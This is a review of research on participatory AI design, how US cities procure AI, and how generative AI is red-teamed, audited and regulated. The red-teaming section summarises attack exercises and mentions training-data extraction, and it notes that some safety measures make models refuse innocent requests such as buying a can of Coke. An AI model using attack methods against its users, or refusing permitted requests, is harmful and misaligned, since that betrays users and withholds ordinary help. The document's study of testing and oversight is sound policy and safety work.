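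Boerstler and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the comparison between different people used all of each person's sessions, while the comparison of people with themselves used one session at a time, and chance affects a model more when it has less data. To measure the effect of chance, the team simulated someone who always followed the same rules, and models of that person's sessions matched only 89% of the time. The difference between 80% and 89% is better evidence that people changed how they decided.

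*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later, larger study that Heidari also co-authored, analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when a question involved more trade-offs.

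The team also found that people who gave steady answers tended to simplify over time, relying more and more on the feature they cared about most. Another 55 people answered inconsistently even though their priorities, as estimated by a model, stayed much the same. A further 153 answered inconsistently and also weighted the features quite differently from one session to the next.

These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. For models trained on one person at a time, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of five points but made more errors for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a choice that a person makes more or less at random. In three of four tests, however,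 errors for the least consistent group grew as more questions passed after training. Constant random noise would not produce that pattern, although growing fatigue might.

Both studies are relevant to how developers train AI on human feedback. Developers often show people two outputs, ask which is better and adjust the model towards their choices. Close calls are the most useful comparisons because they reveal exactly where a person's preference changes, but people's answers to them are also the least stable. Pooling many people's answers would reduce the noise, but it would also bring the problem that averaging creates for minorities.

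When people's answers change, it is also unclear which ones a developer should use. Someone who stops considering how many hours a patient could work may have decided that this is irrelevant to who deserves a kidney, in which case the developer should use the later answers. But the person may just be tired, in which case the developer should use the earlier ones. Because the choices look the same in both cases, Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

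Both studies used hypothetical cases and members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent, or inconsistent in other ways. The findings still give developers good reason to ask difficult questions more than once before basing a moral rule on the answers.

### Deciding whether to build a system at all

A survey about kidneys or car crashes assumes that someone will build the system. For a public agency, the more important decision may be whether to build one at all. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used an AI system to detect fraud for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the system's accusations were false. By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

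*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), which Heidari co-wrote with four others, describes a set of discussion questions meant to catch such problems before an agency commits money to a project. The team worked with 32 people from November 2022 to June 2023: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers such as social workers, and eleven community advocates. Most came from four public agencies and three advocacy groups, some of which represent parents in the child welfare system.

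In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, each participant picked a situation, such as deciding whether to adopt an algorithm that another agency already used. They then listed the questions people should discuss in that situation. They saw earlier participants' suggestions only after giving their own, which made it less likely that everyone would repeat the first person's concerns. The researchers merged and sorted the suggestions between sessions, and later participants commented on the growing list.

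The final version has 132 questions under four headings: goals and intended use, society and law, data and modelling, and the organisation's own governance. More than a third concern goals. They include:

- What evidence is there that the problem exists, and that technology could help?
- Do community members want the same things from the tool as the agency does?
- If the tool worked perfectly, what new problems might it cause elsewhere?
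- How might frontline workers respond to it?

Unlike most checklists for responsible AI, the guidebook lets an agency conclude that it should not build the tool. One agency analyst worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". The analyst's agency had worked hard to make its algorithms fairer, but the analyst wondered whether correcting an algorithm made sense if the system around it was biased.

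There is little evidence that the guidebook has changed any decisions. The partner agencies planned to explore using it in pilots, but Kawakami and colleagues report no results from them. The project's page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), describes version 1 as a work in progress. Involving agency staff in the design probably made the questions more realistic, but it doesn't show that a manager under pressure would stop to discuss them. The current version is also only for agency employees. Community advocates helped write the questions, but an agency can go through all 132 without any residents present.

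### How AI gets past a city's checks

Most American cities buy AI instead of building it, so private companies make many of the decisions that the guidebook covers. Procurement was one of the themes of the July 2023 workshop with NIST, and the Responsible AI initiative's seed fund then supported a study of it. Heidari and six co-authors interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024). Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

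For a large purchase, a city usually publishes its requirements, scores the companies' proposals and negotiates a contract. Each step gives staff a chance to ask about bias or errors. But the interviews revealed several ways for AI to bypass some or all of these steps:

- **Low prices.** Employees can often buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card. Cheap subscriptions and free tools such as ChatGPT fall under the limit.
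- **Donations.** Universities, foundations and companies give AI tools away. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.
- **Shared contracts.** A city can join a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating its terms.
- **Software updates.** A company can add AI features to a product that the city already uses, and staff may be unable to turn them off.

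Price limits are a poor guide to the risks of AI, though they make sense for office furniture, where a more expensive mistake is usually a worse one. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker, which might have used it to improve its models. In some cities, the staff responsible for overseeing AI did not know which tools their colleagues had.

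Even when cities bought AI systems formally, they did not always check them properly. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give people false information. Others asked companies how accuracy varied between demographic groups and got no answer, often because the companies said the information was a trade secret. Several employees discovered harms only after signing a contract, when the terms were difficult to change. One contract limited the city to five phone calls for technical support.

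Three cities had set up a separate review for AI, which could cover free tools as well as expensive ones. The review's value depended on the reviewers' authority. In one city, a policy required their approval, so when a company called basic performance figures "proprietary", an IT director refused to buy the product. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when companies failed to meet the city's standards.

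Johnson and colleagues suggest that cities build the expertise to test products themselves and give reviewers the power to reject a system. They also want researchers to develop common tests, explore independent certification and study how residents could challenge a system before a city buys it. Where negotiation with companies fails, they raise the possibility of regulating the companies directly. Four members of the team also helped produce a guide for local governments, *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025).

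Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through these less formal routes. Nineteen interviews can show why staff use these routes, but not how much AI comes through each one. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented. Small towns, with fewer specialists, may well have less control than the cities in the study.

### What companies tell their customers

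Cities have tried to get better information by working together. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has written a form called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for companies about how their product works, what data they trained it on and how well it performs. Several cities in the procurement study had already borrowed from the form.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) looked at what companies write on these forms. Heidari was the last of the four authors. Two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. The team also interviewed nine people from AI companies and ten from public agencies.

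A buyer could often learn what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score on that subject. Buyers could learn less about training data, for which 22 forms received the lowest score. Some companies wrote only that they had used "tens of thousands of images" or "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". A city could not tell from such an answer whether the data came from places like its own.

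The forms were no clearer about performance. Twenty-one gave no results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance metric. Others made claims such as 90% accuracy in internal tests without describing the test data. One company reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70–90%, which is useful but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. No company reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers had no good way to compare products.

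The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable directory, and companies treated them as advertising. They also feared that competitors would read anything they disclosed, since public records laws can make documents sent to a government available to anyone. Some companies could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it.

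Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. One agency employee described a company that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and to add independent audits, pilots and tests. Their evidence for the forms' weaknesses is stronger than their evidence for the benefits, because anyone can check the scores against the written answers, while the claim about trust rests on what participants said. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition during the study, which gave them a close view of its work but may have made them more sympathetic to it.

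### Is participation worth the cost?

Participation takes time, often from people who have little to spare. In the larger kidney study, 1,410 people took part for $12 an hour, but only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. A parent dealing with a child welfare agency has more at stake than these volunteers, but probably less time. The guidebook's participants recognised the problem and suggested that agencies consider the burdens and risks to community members before inviting them to help.

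A more serious complaint is that participation may be only for show. An agency can hold a meeting, collect opinions and then do what it had already planned. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers agree affected people should take part in designing AI, but that their methods vary enormously and often reflect unspoken disagreements about what participation means.

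Preference surveys are especially open to this criticism because the researcher chooses the options. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) examined systems that assign students to schools according to families' preferences. They argue that satisfying individual preferences can hold back social justice when resources are limited, and that adding up preferences is not enough for democratic control. For instance, a family can rank the schools in its district but can't use the ranking to ask for better ones.

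Heidari and her co-authors make a similar criticism of their own field in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023), where they question the leap from structured surveys to real participation in design. After reviewing the literature and comparing several methods, they propose ten dimensions for judging how far people without technical training take part. This is more useful than asking whether a project is participatory, since almost any project that consults someone could claim to be. Such criteria can expose a token exercise, but they cannot make an agency give up any control.

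Asking people to participate is therefore easiest to justify when they can still change the outcome. Consulting residents about a system before a city signs the contract takes no more of their time than consulting them afterwards, and the city can still decline to sign. Even then, someone needs the authority to refuse. If a city's own AI reviewers can only advise, residents who join the discussion are unlikely to have more influence than the reviewers.

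## How should generative AI be tested and regulated?

An official with the authority to refuse an AI product still needs a way to test it. Governments and companies have often tested generative AI by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for a system's flaws. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union might behave, and computer security experts later adopted it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times and called on NIST to develop standards for it.

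### What counts as red-teaming?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, including Heidari as the last of five authors, asked whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough to base rules on. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises that the organisers had described publicly. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

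The six had little in common beyond the name. Some teams looked for particular dangers, such as risks to national security, while others were told to find anything "harmful". Developers hoped a vague brief would make testers explore widely, but some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harmful answers were easiest to get.

Crowd workers and conference visitors spent 30–50 minutes on a task and could only send the model questions and read its answers. Experts had fewer time limits and sometimes received versions without safety filters. Two of the reports mention six or seven months of testing before release. Some developers also used language models as testers, which usually required full access to the tested model's inner workings.

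Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, including one full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers often disclosed crowd workers' pay but not the cost of expert teams, so an outside group could not easily estimate the cost of a serious test. All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold the model. The reports often included too little detail about repairs for an outsider to judge whether they had worked.

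Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They still see value in red-teaming, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They could study only what companies chose to publish, so their evidence is stronger for the complaint about disclosure than for any verdict on companies' internal testing.

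They also argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images, and 19 only with harms that the authors consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data. Guarding against disputed harms can make a model refuse innocent requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke. But the two categories are not clearly separate. The authors class phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords, as unacceptable everywhere, yet a company might want some to train its staff. A harm can also be serious even if people disagree about where it begins.

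Testing practice has since become more settled, at least at Microsoft. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the company's account of its own work, reports that Microsoft used a common scheme to describe threats when testing more than 100 products. The testers imitated real attacks on whole products instead of relying on safety scores for the model alone.

### The workshop for NIST

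The Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative held their one-day workshop in February 2024 to help NIST write guidelines for red-teaming. Elham Tabassi of NIST explained the agency's duties under the executive order. Heidari then presented the findings on the six exercises and proposed criteria for the guidelines. The white paper that followed in March, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), sets these out under the same three stages as a list of questions in the research paper:

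| Stage | In both documents | Only in the white paper | Only in the research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The version under test and its safeguards; the threat; the specific flaw sought; the measure of success; the team | Whether the target is the model alone or the system around it | How much risk is acceptable; why this flaw comes first; what incentives the testers have |
| During | Time and computing power; instructions; access; permitted methods; AI tools | Nothing substantial | Why the team uses those tools |
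| After | Who sees the report; whether the exercise succeeded; how to reduce the risks found | Who can verify the report | What the exercise cost; who must make the repairs, and how anyone will check that they work |

Heidari therefore took most of the research paper's questions into the workshop. She added a question about the wider system, which matters because the research paper mainly considers models on their own, while the workshop ended by recommending tests of whole systems. The questions missing from the white paper mostly concern money and responsibility, and the companies had disclosed little about either. However, Feffer and colleagues revised their paper after the workshop and may have added some of these questions then.

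President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, he issued a new order on 23 January directing his advisers to identify any actions under the old one that conflicted with his policy. By then, SC Media reported, many of the old order's deadlines had passed and NIST had published a good deal of guidance.

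In July 2024 NIST released a first draft of guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models. It released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March, well after the revocation. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a company blog post (Werner, 2024), describes the draft as still active in August 2025. It is unclear whether NIST has finished it since, or whether Heidari's criteria influenced it. The draft is voluntary, and it covers only misuse, so it is narrower than the testing guidelines the workshop discussed.

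### A branch of cybersecurity?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), by Sinha, Grimes and five colleagues, including Heidari and Feffer, argues that cybersecurity already offers much of the structure AI red-teaming lacks. It points out that a chatbot or a self-driving car is one or more AI models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, will miss some of the ways to attack the system.

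AI and cybersecurity red teams have rarely combined their skills. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses or preparing the exercise with the system's owner.

Cybersecurity teams normally agree written rules with the system's owner before a test, covering its scope, its limits and the testers' legal protection. They imitate attackers with realistic aims and resources, and have procedures for warning affected companies before publishing a flaw. In AI, such warnings do not always reach every affected company. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

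Cybersecurity teams would also have to change how they work. Changing a few lines of code often fixes an ordinary bug, but many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that slight changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and they have made little progress on a defence. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend building other protections around the model instead of relying on it to be secure.

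Critics of this approach argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own reporting centres and reward schemes for people who find flaws. They fear that a structure taken from cybersecurity will not suit a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software. That is a good answer where there is an attacker, but a chatbot can also harm a distressed user without any attack. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists. A psychologist could judge the harmful answers a team finds, but harm that builds up over months of ordinary use may need a different kind of study.

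*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a wider inquiry, in which red-teaming means thinking critically about whether a proposed solution suits a problem, and this takes more than tests by technical staff. It also criticizes AI teams for ignoring decades of cybersecurity practice and focusing too narrowly on the model, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether social harm is one more item for a security team to check or a reason to question the product itself.

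### What goes wrong in practice

Records of real incidents offer a check on what testers choose to look for. Li, Bickersteth, Heidari and four colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* from two public databases whose staff review each report by hand. Two of the seven practised on a tenth of the reports, then classified the rest separately and settled every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups of people harmed, and every apparent cause.

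The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 incidents, or about 40%. Many involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Developers' collection or use of data was a cause in 86 incidents, and people's undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI in another 80. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 56. Some of these were court cases in which lawyers cited rulings that did not exist.

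Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The most frequent harms were to people's autonomy, mostly through impersonation, and all but one of these fell on someone other than the user. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens a common source of accountability, because people who choose to use a risky product usually bear some of its risk. The victim of a deepfake cannot switch to a safer product, so the developer has less reason to protect them unless the law or an outside body intervenes.

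The results also suggest a limit to red-teaming. Weakness against prompts designed to make a model misbehave was a cause in only 19 incidents, and failed safety filters in 13. A fraudster who wants a cloned voice, for example, may use a voice-cloning tool without any safeguard failing. But the figures may be low partly because developers already test for these weaknesses, and because news stories about scams rarely explain how the scammer got the model to produce the material, so they don't show that such testing is a waste of time.

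News reports are also an uneven sample because deepfakes attract attention, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find during development. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes gradual harms such as a loss of skills. The researchers assumed harm had occurred when a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they counted the advice as wrong. The figures are a better guide to the kinds of harm that occur than to how common each one is.

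An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found nearly the opposite, that most of the harm affected the system's own users and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the nature of generative AI. That probably explains part of it, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, so the difference in method may also have contributed.

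Li and colleagues recommend teaching the public what these systems can and cannot do, and marking or detecting AI-made content. They also want regulators to look more closely at openly available models, because every tool they could identify behind fake pornographic images was built on such a model.

### Why a weak safety rule can backfire

When one company builds an application on another's model, a regulator must decide which of them to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this choice with a mathematical game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it to a particular use such as medical screening.

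The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

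Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement is more expensive than the last. Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the companies always split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
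|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 in safety, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. A legal minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds it, because the generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even without help. By contributing nothing, the generalist loses some revenue but saves the cost of its own safety work, and comes out slightly ahead. The specialist pays for all the safety, stops at the legal minimum, and still makes a small profit.

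In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. With a lower minimum, the generalist earns more by contributing as before, and a higher one requires more safety than the companies would have provided without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this shape, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that lowers safety, provided both companies receive part of the revenue. The reduction may be small, as in their own example, where the companies bargain over the split and a minimum of 0.49 cuts safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

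A strict rule on the specialist alone can raise safety, but in the example it leaves the specialist with no profit. Strict rules on both companies raise safety to the same level and leave both better off than they were without regulation. The companies could have agreed to this voluntarily, but neither could have trusted the other to keep to it. If the generalist voluntarily raised its level to 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to about 0.13. A legal minimum for each company prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

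The result depends heavily on the assumption that the specialist can make up for safety work the generalist leaves undone. This is doubtful for some flaws, especially when the specialist does not know what data went into the model, as is the case for some companies that sell AI to cities. The result also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they did not, neither company would voluntarily provide any safety, so a weak rule could not reduce it. In the game, everyone can also measure safety as a single number, and the regulator always catches offenders.

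Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that some rules help and others do harm. The simulations use the same basic assumptions, so they cannot show how real companies would respond. The model gives regulators good reason to ask what a rule on one company will lead the other to stop doing, but they cannot use it to determine where to set the minimum.

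### Who checks the developers?

Any such rule needs someone to measure safety, and developers have an interest in the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), with Heidari and Ghani as senior authors, presents a procedure for outsiders to follow. "Assurance" is an accounting term. In the paper, an audit looks mainly at a finished system's results, whereas assurance also examines how the system is built and ideally starts during development.

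An assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the work and collects data, code and documents. A scoring grid describes four levels of quality, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for both the process and the results at each stage. The final report gives an overall grade and recommends improvements. One possible grade is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which would at least make a developer's secrecy visible.

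The team tried the procedure on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about an abandoned tool for labelling business documents. One said that leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI. Another described "building something that no one was asking for", because nobody had properly consulted the intended users at the start. At a public agency, the team interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance. A staff member who used it wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out.

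Six specialists in AI governance and auditing also heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure and thought it thorough and easy to learn. These results are encouraging but modest, because the researchers tested their own procedure, interviewed nobody who needed housing, and did not collect the data or performance records needed to grade either system's results. The interviews uncovered real problems, but a simpler set of questions might have uncovered them too. The accounting firm PwC, which could benefit from a market for AI assurance, sponsors the CMU centre that helped to fund the work.

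The greatest obstacle may be persuading companies to take part. One specialist could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because its own staff would know the system better. Kim and colleagues agree that companies lack incentives. They suggest starting with an assessment at the planning stage, when changes are cheapest, and studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies.

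The largest developers have begun to give outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR would have access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the law as the first state law to do so.
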